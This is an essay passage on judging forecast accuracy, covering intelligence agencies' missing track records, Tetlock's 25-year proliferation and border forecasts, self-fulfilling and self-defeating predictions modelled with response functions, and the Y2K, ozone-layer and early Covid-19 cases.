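### US intelligence does not keep score

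American intelligence agencies also produce thousands of more specific judgements, which would be easier to score. Yet Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, found that the agencies had never systematically measured how accurate these were. Reviewers inside the agencies graded analysts' reasoning and use of sources, and investigators studied famous failures, such as the estimates of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, but neither kind of review shows how often the agencies are right.

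Few people, including the region's own leaders, expected the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 to spread so far, and some members of Congress criticized the surprise as another intelligence failure. Friedman and Zeckhauser thought it might reflect the unpredictability of the Middle East more than the performance of the intelligence agencies. But the agencies had no record of their other forecasts for the region, so they couldn't show that this miss was unusual.

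A checker can collect everything a team called "unlikely" and count how much of it happened. Many officials and scholars thought such a record was impossible. Some argued that every intelligence question is unique, so nobody can find out whether an event with a 60% chance happens 60% of the time. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that the purpose is to judge the analysts, not to measure the chance of one event.

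Analysts also do not have to write numbers in their reports. The agencies already used a scale of seven expressions, from "remote" to "almost certain". If these are evenly spaced, each covers about 14 percentage points, and a scorer can use the midpoint, which makes "likely" roughly 65%. This is crude, but it would show whether "very likely" events happened more often than "likely" ones.

Comparisons between analysts need more care, because some subjects are easier to forecast. The best possible forecast for a coin toss is 50%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.25. The best forecast for drawing an ace from a shuffled pack is one in thirteen, which gives an average score of about 0.07. An analyst who forecasts aces would therefore get a better (lower) score than one who forecasts coin tosses, even if both are equally skilled, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would compare only analysts who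 work on similar questions.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also doubt that scoring would cost too much. Abbot Smith, an intelligence official, had estimated that a checker would need to read at least 25,000 judgements to cover nearly twenty years of work. They answer that four people could keep up if each checked one judgement a day. With weekends and holidays off, it would take five or six, still a tiny team for a government that spends so much on intelligence.

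### How Global Trends ended

On August 20, 2025, ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation under Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, that abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote Global Trends. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda. Gabbard's staff had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards of analysis and conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

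Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the Global Trends series had a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials told *The New York Times* that the series' warnings about climate change got in the way of the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels.

ODNI's statement mentions no forecast from an earlier edition that had turned out wrong. A forecast can conflict with the president's priorities and still be accurate. But the group's defenders had no systematic record of accuracy to cite either. Friedman and Zeckhauser had warned that without such data, arguments about intelligence would look partisan and uninformed. A good record might not have saved the group, but it would have let both sides argue about accuracy as well as motives.

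Nobody has revived the series, whose last edition was Global Trends 2040, from March 2021. Gabbard resigned in mid-2026, and the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as the new director (Griffin, *Estimating the estimators*). The council still exists but is in a weaker position. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, November 2026) reported that the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the council in 2025 and had only recently started again on some of them.

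The remaining reports look less far ahead. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) focuses mainly on the next year. Former council forecasters write *Top 10 Global Risks*, an annual list from the Stimson Center, a think tank. Straight Arrow News points out that a future government would need a new team and months of preparation to revive Global Trends. Checking the old editions would be easier, and those for 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025 have reached their target years.

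### Probabilities for world politics, 25 years on

Forecasts about world politics can be scored over decades if they give probabilities for precise events. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using answers that Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the claim with a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move.

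Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of them counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists in borders and secession. For each subject, Tetlock and colleagues compared the specialists with the other participants, who were highly educated generalists.

The researchers chose subjects where change is rare but possible. Only three countries on the nuclear lists tested weapons, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the three countries account for five changes in 42 questions, or 12% over 25 years. Borders changed in nine of 40 cases, or 23%.

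The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. "No change" is a baseline that puts every probability at zero.

| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
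| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists only matched a forecast of "no change" over five years, but over 25 years their loss was less than half that forecast's. They also beat a baseline that always predicted the true frequency of change, which is known only in hindsight. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. When specialists gave a change a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists, so they did not do well simply by predicting change more often.

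Specialists in borders had no such advantage, and their scores matched the generalists' at all three horizons. Over 25 years, they assigned a 37% probability to the changes that happened, slightly less than the generalists' 41%.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues discuss two explanations from other political scientists. Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that outsiders can't easily see. Building a bomb takes known technical steps, while borders change for many unrelated reasons. Etel Solingen suspected that generalists expect any capable country with dangerous neighbours to want a bomb. The answers fit this fairly well, since generalists gave Taiwan a 7% chance and Saudi Arabia 14%, while specialists gave them 1% and 6%.

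By contrast, Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* said that expertise "appears overrated", though he was impressed that forecasters put over 90% of events on the right side of 50%. That 90% is less impressive when compared with a baseline, as with Finley's tornado forecasts. Across all three horizons, specialists were right 96% of the time on nuclear weapons and 90% on borders, while always predicting "no change" would have been right about 92% and 85% of the time.

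Poast also objected to yes-or-no questions, because good theories make conditional forecasts. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concluded that the forecast was quite accurate. It would be fairer to call the forecast untested, since nobody could observe how Europe would have fared without NATO.

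Asking about several horizons lets researchers check whether a person's forecasts are consistent without waiting for the outcomes. If the risk is the same each year, someone who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates for longer horizons too little by this standard, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. The check is limited because a forecaster may have good reason to expect the risk to change.

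The study's results are encouraging, but they come from small groups, and the nuclear specialists' success in spotting change is based on only three countries. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, so people had to round small risks, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

### When near misses count as hits

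Events over the period might also have gone differently, so Tetlock and colleagues changed some outcomes and scored the forecasts again. A few changes concerned disputed facts. For example, treating the border between China and India as having moved raised both groups' 25-year loss from 0.15 to 0.17. With the other changes, they tested how the scores would differ if a near miss had been a hit.

Iran was the only nuclear case that the researchers and their colleagues judged at least moderately plausible. Specialists gave it an average probability of 52% over 25 years, and generalists 46%. Iran did not declare a bomb, so those averages give the specialists a loss of 0.27 and the generalists 0.21. If it had, the losses would have been 0.23 and 0.29, and the specialists would have scored better on Iran.

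Across all the nuclear questions, recoding Iran slightly increased the specialists' lead, from 0.40 to 0.43 on a standardised scale. When the researchers imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got the bomb, both groups' losses rose sharply and the lead fell to 0.36. Tetlock and colleagues later wrote that the lead would "vanish fast" if the arms race spread through the Arab world and beyond. For the border questions, the researchers imagined that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded. The losses rose slightly, and there was still no clear difference between specialists and generalists.

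The ranking reversed on the question of nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the generalists put it at 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had occurred by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. If one had occurred between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 for the specialists and 0.37 for the generalists.

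Recoding shows how much a ranking depends on a few events, but forecasters can also use it to excuse their errors. Those who were wrong often say they were almost right, and someone has to decide which near misses count. A scorer should therefore publish the original result next to any recoded one and apply the same recoding to every forecaster.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different scoring rule for catastrophes, the logarithmic score, which assigns a loss of −ln(p) when an event forecast with probability p happens. If a catastrophe occurs, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, with losses of 0.98 and 0.998. The logarithmic losses are 4.6 and 6.9. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss small risks, but the lower forecast still scores better as long as the catastrophe doesn't happen.

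No scoring rule can determine the true risk from one run of history. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been 5% every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of avoiding it for those 25 years.

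## How a published forecast can change what it predicts

The experts in Tetlock's long-range study gave their probabilities to researchers, and probably no government changed its plans as a result. Foresight bodies publish their forecasts because they want people to act, and those actions may make the forecasts wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that made it invalid, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

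### The bank run and the wheat harvest

The best-known example, from Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten more depositors, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make the account true. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit.

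Whoever started the rumour could cite the bank's collapse as proof that they had been right from the start. Merton called the result a "reign of error". Scoring forecasts by hit rate would repeat the mistake, because the rumour would count as a hit.

Merton exposed such an error by looking for places where people had stopped acting on the belief. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Merton argued that exclusion had left many Black workers with few other jobs, and that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had let them in. A scorer can rarely make this comparison for a national warning, because a country that has heard the warning can't also be observed without it.

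Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote, which cites his 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of social action. The standard example comes from the philosopher Roger Buck, whom Harel (2026) quotes in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An economist predicts a wheat glut and a sharp fall in the price. Growers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so the glut doesn't happen and the price may even rise a little.

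### From publication to outcome

Buck's forecast worked through a chain of causes. The economist published it, growers believed it and acted on it, and their actions changed the harvest. If any link is missing, the forecast has no effect by this route.

A forecast can change what it predicts only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. In this sense, a secret report that a minister reads is public, while one posted on a website that nobody visits is effectively private.

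The reader must then change their own estimate. A minister won't do this if they think the agency always exaggerates or if they already expected an attack.

The new estimate also has to change a decision. If securing the grid would cost 30% of the loss from an attack, then under Palmer and Richardson's rule a minister should secure it only if the probability of an attack is above 30%. A report that raises the minister's estimate from 10% to 25% therefore doesn't change the decision, but one that raises it from 25% to 35% does. The minister also needs money and enough time to act, just as a grower has to read the wheat forecast before sowing to make much use of it.

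Finally, the action people take in response to the forecast has to affect the outcome. A comet forecast may persuade thousands of people to buy telescopes, but that doesn't change the comet's path.

The total effect can be small because every step has to happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the minister reads the report, a 50% chance that a minister who reads it believes it, and a 50% chance that one who believes it acts. Acting would cut the risk of an attack from 60% to 10%. The chance that all three steps happen is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%, so the report lowers the overall risk by only ten percentage points, to 50%.

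One forecast can also prompt several reactions with opposing effects. Patomäki, in *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, gives the example of a credible forecast of higher inflation. The central bank may act to curb inflation, while workers ask for higher wages and companies raise prices. The forecast is self-defeating if the central bank's actions have the stronger effect, and self-fulfilling if the wage demands and price increases do.

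### Which forecasts count as reflexive

Philosophers call forecasts that affect their own truth "reflexive", but they disagree about the definition. In 1963, Buck proposed four conditions for calling a forecast reflexive. First, it would have turned out differently if its author had kept it private (or, for a private forecast, had published it). Second, its publication gave people beliefs that affected what they did. Third, those people believed the forecast itself and acted on it. Fourth, something about its publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

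In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*, Adolf Grünbaum approved of the last condition, but it fits foresight bodies badly. Governments set up these bodies to get warnings they can respond to. Buck's definition would exclude a warning if everyone expected the government's response, however much the warning had changed the risk.

Later philosophers, including Romanos and Kopec, proposed a broader definition, under which a forecast is reflexive if the way its author spread it helped make it true or false. Harel thinks this is too broad for a theory of how people react to predictions. For example, a scholar might predict how many articles will appear in certain open journals and publish the prediction in one of them. If the total would have been one short without that article, publishing the prediction made it true, although nobody believed it or reacted to it.

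The broader definition is more useful for scoring. A report that alerts attackers to a weakness in the power grid raises the risk of an attack whether or not they believe its probabilities. Kopec also requires only that spreading the forecast change the probability of the event, which suits a forecast of 70% because a single outcome can't make it true or false.

### The response function

Let the response function r(p) be the chance of an event once a foresight body has published the probability p. A published forecast is correct if r(p) = p, meaning the stated probability is still right after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

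Publishing a forecast of 0% is different from publishing no forecast, because a reassuring forecast can make people careless. The examples below leave out this difference, so r(0) in them is the risk if the body publishes no forecast.

The table shows three invented response functions. In the first two, an agency forecasts an attack on the power grid. In the third, a foresight body forecasts that rival AI firms will stop testing their models for dangerous abilities before release.

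| Published probability | Grid: gradual response | Grid: action only above 50% | Firms drop safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 60% | 16% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 60% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 90% | 15% | 10% | 64% |

### A gradual response

In the first case, the government spends more on security as the forecast gets more alarming, and r(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Setting p = 0.6 − 0.5p gives 1.5p = 0.6, so the only correct forecast is 40%.

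An agency that ignores its own influence would publish 60%, the risk if the government does nothing, and the government's response would lower the risk to 30%. If the agency then revised its forecast to 30%, the government would do less and the risk would rise to 45%. Every correction seems to make the forecast wrong again, which is why many people thought correct public forecasts were impossible.

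In this example, repeated corrections converge on 40% because each one halves the error. But an agency that knows the response function can skip them by solving r(p) = p and publishing 40% at once. This works even when the corrections would never converge. If r(p) were 1 − p, an agency that started at 60% would correct to 40%, then back to 60%, and so on, but solving the equation would give the right forecast, 50%, from the start.

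### A threshold

Now suppose the government acts only when the published probability is above 50%, and the risk is 10% with action and 60% without it. Then no published probability is correct. A forecast of 50% or less is too low, because the government does nothing and the risk is 60%. A higher forecast leads the government to act, which lowers the risk to 10%, so that forecast is too high.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a starker version, in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above a half, and distancing always works. Thresholds are common in practice. For example, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose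 predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing between forecasts at random. Suppose the agency has 100 similar risks and randomly picks 80 to publish at 50% and 20 to publish at 51%. The government acts only on the 20, so chance decides which places get protection. About 48 attacks follow among the 80 and about two among the 20. A checker who grouped the two forecasts together would find almost perfect calibration, because the average forecast was about 50% and about 50 of the 100 possible attacks happened. Yet the risk was 60% where the agency had said 50%, and 10% where it had said 51%.

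The forecaster can learn to do this from past forecasts and outcomes, without knowing the response function. But the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many. A body that makes a few comparable forecasts in a decade would never make enough of them to learn this way.

Suppose instead that the agency isn't sure where the threshold is, and thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%. A forecast of 47.5% then has a one-in-four chance of triggering action, so the agency should expect a risk of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast like this, which matches the forecaster's beliefs after making it, as a fixed point. The forecast is honest, but if the threshold is 50%, the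 true risk is 60%.

### A forecast that feeds itself

In the third case, each firm fears falling behind competitors that skip safety tests, so a forecast that others will skip them makes it more tempted to do the same. Merton described a similar process in which two states believe war is inevitable and arm against each other, making war more likely. With r(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, the forecast is correct when p = r(p), which happens at p = 25%.

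A self-fulfilling forecast can still be inaccurate. If the body publishes 60%, it raises the chance from 10% to 46%, so its forecast is 14 points too high. A table by Henshel, which Patomäki reproduces, distinguishes forecasts of direction from forecasts of a precise number. A self-fulfilling reaction makes a forecast of direction, such as "safety testing will decline", more accurate. Its effect on the accuracy of a precise number is uncertain, because the reaction can also push the outcome past that number.

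If the body published 25% for many similar cases, the event would happen in about a quarter of them. A checker would find the forecasts very well calibrated and have no way of knowing that publishing them had raised the rate from 10% to 25%.

### When a correct forecast exists

Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and in the same year Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). All three proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits, as a probability always does, and if the response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

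Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof by drawing a curve in a square, with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response curve starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, because a chance can't be less than 0%. It ends on the right edge, at or below the diagonal, because a chance can't be more than 100%. If the curve can be drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

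The difference r(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0 and zero or negative at p = 1, so if r is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Forecasts with more than two possible outcomes need a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

This proof does not cover the threshold response, which jumps from 60% to 10% and so crosses the diagonal without touching it. Other thresholds would still allow a correct forecast. If the government acted only above 70%, a forecast of 60% would be correct because it would trigger no action. If it acted above 5%, a forecast of 10% would be correct because it would trigger action. The agency has no correct forecast to publish only when the threshold lies between the risk with action and the risk without it.

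Continuity can fail in less obvious ways. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Several correct forecasts, good and bad

If a continuous response falls as the forecast rises, or rises but always by less than the forecast does, it meets the diagonal only once, so there is one correct forecast. An S-shaped response, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, can meet the diagonal three times, giving three correct forecasts.

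Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run. Their response function is

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those forecasts is correct if published. The 60% forecast is unstable, however. If the newspaper publishes 50%, the chance of a run is about 48%, and if it keeps correcting its forecast to match, the forecast will fall towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the chance is about 72%, and the corrections will raise the forecast towards 90%.

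The same bank with the same depositors will therefore probably survive or probably fail, depending on which correct forecast the newspaper prints. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both the 10% and the 90% forecast, even though the difference between the two outcomes matters a great deal to depositors.

In the gradual grid example, the only correct forecast is 40%, but publishing it leaves a 40% risk of attack. If the agency published 100% instead, the risk would fall to 10% and the forecast would be wrong by 90 points. In Murphy's terms, that forecast has very low quality but may have high value. The benefit might not last, because a government that noticed the exaggeration would trust the next warning less, and the response function would change.

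### When nobody knows the response function

The main practical objection to these results is that forecasters rarely know r(p). Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast, so even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may never find it.

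The correct forecast can depend heavily on how much the government trusts the agency. If the government only half trusts the agency and so reacts half as strongly to each forecast, the response in the gradual case becomes 0.6 − 0.25p, and the correct forecast rises from 40% to 48%. If the government ignores the agency, the correct forecast is 60%.

Palacio-Vera's model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. If almost everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's credibility becomes the main obstacle. Firms that drop safety tests because their rivals do are trackers, so the result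 for hermits may not apply where a self-fulfilling forecast would do most harm. That result also depends on people revising their expectations after repeated forecast errors, and few foresight bodies forecast the same thing often enough for that.

A forecaster who doesn't know the response function may still be able to put limits on it. If publication can move the risk by at most five percentage points, publishing the private estimate adds an error of at most five points. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short time horizons so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the figures. Setting a limit doesn't help the power-grid agency, whose forecast can move the risk by 50 points.

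Knowing the direction of the response also helps narrow down the correct forecast. Suppose higher forecasts never raise the risk, and the agency believes that publishing 60% would bring it down to 30%. Any forecast above 60% would be too high, because the risk would be at most 30%, and any forecast below 30% would be too low, because the risk would be at least 30%. If there is a correct forecast, it must therefore be between 30% and 60%. The agency can find this range by estimating the response to a single forecast.

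With rough limits on the whole curve, the agency can narrow the range a little further. Suppose the response is a straight line, the risk without a warning is between 50% and 70%, and each extra ten points in the forecast lowers the risk by three to seven points. The correct forecast is then at least 0.5/1.7, or 29%, and at most 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The agency can't simply publish that range, because these limits describe reactions to a single number, and the government might react differently to a range.

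A scorer can use the same limits afterwards to rule out 70%, unless the agency meant that figure as the risk if the government did nothing. The limits don't show whether 35% or 50% would have been the better forecast.

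## Heeded warnings, false alarms and forecasts that bring themselves about

Once a forecast's target date has passed, a scorer no longer needs the whole response function. The scorer knows what the foresight body published, what people did and what happened, and lacks only the chance of the event if nobody had acted on the forecast. If that chance was high and people's actions reduced it, they averted the event. If it was low all along, the warning was a false alarm. A self-made outcome is one that would have been unlikely if people had not believed the forecast and acted on it.

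### Four tests

Nobody can observe the missing number, but a scorer can estimate it by comparing places that acted with places that did not. Suppose twenty similar countries received the power-grid warning and ten of them tightened security. If the warning was sound, with a 70% risk of attack under the old security and 10% under the new, about seven of the ten countries that did not act would suffer an attack, and about one of the ten that did. If the agency exaggerated and the risks were 10% and 5%, about one of the countries that did not act would suffer an attack, and perhaps none of the others. A scorer can tell these explanations apart by comparing all twenty countries, but could hardly do so from a single country that was not attacked.

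Real countries are less alike than that, and one country's actions can affect another. Attackers who meet better defences in one country may move to its neighbour, which makes the defences look more useful than they were. Repairs in one country may also protect others, which hides the benefit of the repairs.

Where no comparison exists, researchers can simulate what would have happened without the action. The simulation is more trustworthy if the same model reproduces what happened when people did act. Its weak point is usually the assumption about what people would have done instead, since few would do nothing during a disaster.

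A third kind of evidence is precursors and near misses, which are smaller or earlier versions of the event that occurred before the action took effect. These events actually happened, unlike the alternative outcomes that Tetlock and colleagues imagined when they recoded their results.

Finally, a scorer can check the dates. An action that began before the forecast can't be a response to it, and a trend already under way needs another explanation. The dates matter most when deciding whether a forecast deserves credit for an averted disaster, because people can avert one for other reasons.

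### The year-2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, many experts warned that computers and the chips inside lifts, vehicles and factory equipment would fail on January 1, 2000. Estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing range from about US$300 billion, in The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, to US$500 billion. When the date came, a US spy satellite went out of action for a few days, according to The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, but most other failures were trivial.

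*What we got wrong*, from the European Union's Institute for Security Studies, counts Y2K among its "successful warnings" but doesn't test the claim. The economist John Quiggin tested it in *The Y2K scare* (2005) and concluded that most of the money was wasted. He had published sceptical articles in 1999, so he was defending his own forecast, but he had also committed himself before the result was known.

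His best evidence is a comparison between countries. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe ignored the problem almost entirely. Taskforce 2000, a British group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw embassy staff from some unprepared countries. None of these places had serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also reopened with few problems, including those in countries that had spent heavily.

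The result surprised people who had run the Y2K repair programmes. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news report that the Cult Education Institute reposted, quotes Maggie Parent, a banker who worked on the international effort. She said the question of how the late starters had managed was "plaguing all of us", even if some of her colleagues would not say so.

*Y2K aftermath* (CFO, 2000) defended the spending by arguing that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Newsday made a similar point twenty years later. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that, on the standard account, the least advanced users should have suffered most, because they relied on the oldest machines and programs.

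The other reply is that late starters could use what the Americans had learned. Quiggin objects that this knowledge would have helped little if, as the experts had claimed, someone had to check every device. He is right about embedded chips and about software that companies had written for themselves. But when a supplier corrects a commercial program, every customer who installs the new version benefits, including those in late-starting countries such as Italy. Comparing late starters with the United States therefore understates what the repairs achieved for commercial software, though probably not for the embedded chips in power stations and lifts, which people feared most.

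Evidence from before 2000 supports the same conclusion as the comparison. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new date early. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many afterwards. Quiggin knew of no critical system that failed in 1999 and concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

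That goes a little too far. Suppose critical failures occurred independently, with 35% due in 1999. If about nine were expected in total, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none that year, so the lack of failures in 1999 is consistent with five or six later, but not with hundreds. However, the experts feared that one failure would trigger others, so failures might not have been independent, and the 1999 record might have been little evidence about that risk. Many of the systems that passed the early test had also been repaired.

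The Year 2000 bug was real, and audits of 100,000 British personal computers in 1998 found that a quarter could not handle the change of date. In American surveys, more than 70% of companies reported date-related glitches before the new year, but the public noticed hardly any of them. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, took this as evidence that companies could fix most problems without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin concluded from it that only critical systems should have been repaired in advance and everything else when it broke, a policy he calls "fix on failure".

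The dates show that the warnings caused the spending on repairs. Programmers had known about the Year 2000 bug since the 1980s, but President Clinton created a council to deal with it only in February 1998, after public alarm had grown. The forecast therefore had a large effect on behaviour. The repairs prevented some failures, especially in old financial systems, but the case that they averted a general collapse is weak.

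### The ozone layer

The first of the four tests does not work for ozone. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, spread through the whole atmosphere, so other countries' emissions still depleted the ozone above a country that had banned them.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that eventually phased the gases out.

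The Antarctic ozone hole was a precursor, since it showed that severe depletion could happen. It was also a missed event. It came much sooner than the models had predicted because they lacked the reactions that occur on cloud particles in the polar cold. In 1987 scientists flew research aircraft into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. That measurement is the main reason to believe that chlorine was destroying the ozone, and it does not depend on guesses about what would have happened without a treaty.

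Later, in 2009, a team led by Paul Newman of NASA modelled a world that never restricted CFCs, including the chemistry and the changes in winds and radiation. In their simulation, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Newman's colleague Richard Stolarski conceded in Live Science's *Earth's Future* that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct" but thought the basic result was clear. A newer simulation, which Refractor describes, added the damage that ultraviolet light does to plants, which would then absorb less carbon dioxide, leaving more to warm the climate.

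In the newer model, CFC use grows by 3% a year and reaches ten times its 1987 level by 2065. Governments seem unlikely to have allowed this as skin cancers multiplied, and chemical companies might have switched to substitutes anyway. The simulations therefore show what would have happened if nobody had ever responded. Comparing the real world with one that signed a treaty in 2000 instead of 1987 would have been a fairer way to judge what the Montreal Protocol itself achieved, and the difference would have been smaller.

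Even so, this is the strongest case of the three for "averted". Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and then declined, as expected from the chemistry after the controls, and ozone stopped falling. The treaty's dates also fit, although the discovery of the hole deserves part of the credit. The 1974 warning had led a few countries to ban sprays, but a worldwide agreement required an observed disaster.

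### Epidemic projections in early 2020

On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on the new coronavirus. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in what they called the unlikely event that neither governments nor individuals changed their behaviour. Britain went into lockdown a week later, and by the summer it had recorded roughly a tenth as many deaths as projected. Critics said the model had been wildly wrong, while its defenders credited the lockdown for the lower toll.

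New York City's death toll makes Imperial's projection for the United States look plausible. The projection amounts to about 0.7% of the population dying over the whole epidemic. From mid-March to early May 2020, New York had about 24,000 more deaths than usual, or nearly 0.3% of its population, even though it shut schools and most businesses early in that period. Britain also went on to record more than 200,000 Covid deaths, and the United States over a million, even though vaccines arrived within a year.

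Sweden kept most businesses and schools for younger children open, and by the end of June 2020 its Covid-19 death rate was roughly ten times Norway's. The comparison suggests that stricter measures saved lives, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody reacts, because Swedes also worked from home and travelled less.

In April 2020 Jasmine Gardner and colleagues at Uppsala University used a model similar to Imperial's to estimate that, under Sweden's existing strategy, about 96,000 Swedes would die by the end of June, with a lower bound of 52,000. Sweden broadly kept its strategy, and about 5,400 died. Sweden had no lockdown that could have averted the rest of the projected deaths. The researchers' projection for that policy was wrong, perhaps because they underestimated how much people would change their behaviour without orders.

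Voluntary caution also complicates the simulations. Seth Flaxman and colleagues, another team with members at Imperial, estimated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by early May 2020. Their model let the virus's spread change mainly when governments introduced measures, so the estimate included the effect of whatever people had done on their own. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared customer visits to American shops on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Visits had fallen by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only about seven percentage points of that.

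Changes in behaviour therefore very likely averted many deaths in the spring of 2020, but it is much less certain how many of those deaths the lockdowns averted. The influence of Imperial's report is the hardest to establish. It came out at the right time to have had an effect, but the British government announced its first strong advice against social contact the same day, and people had been watching the hospitals of northern Italy for weeks.

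### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmaps

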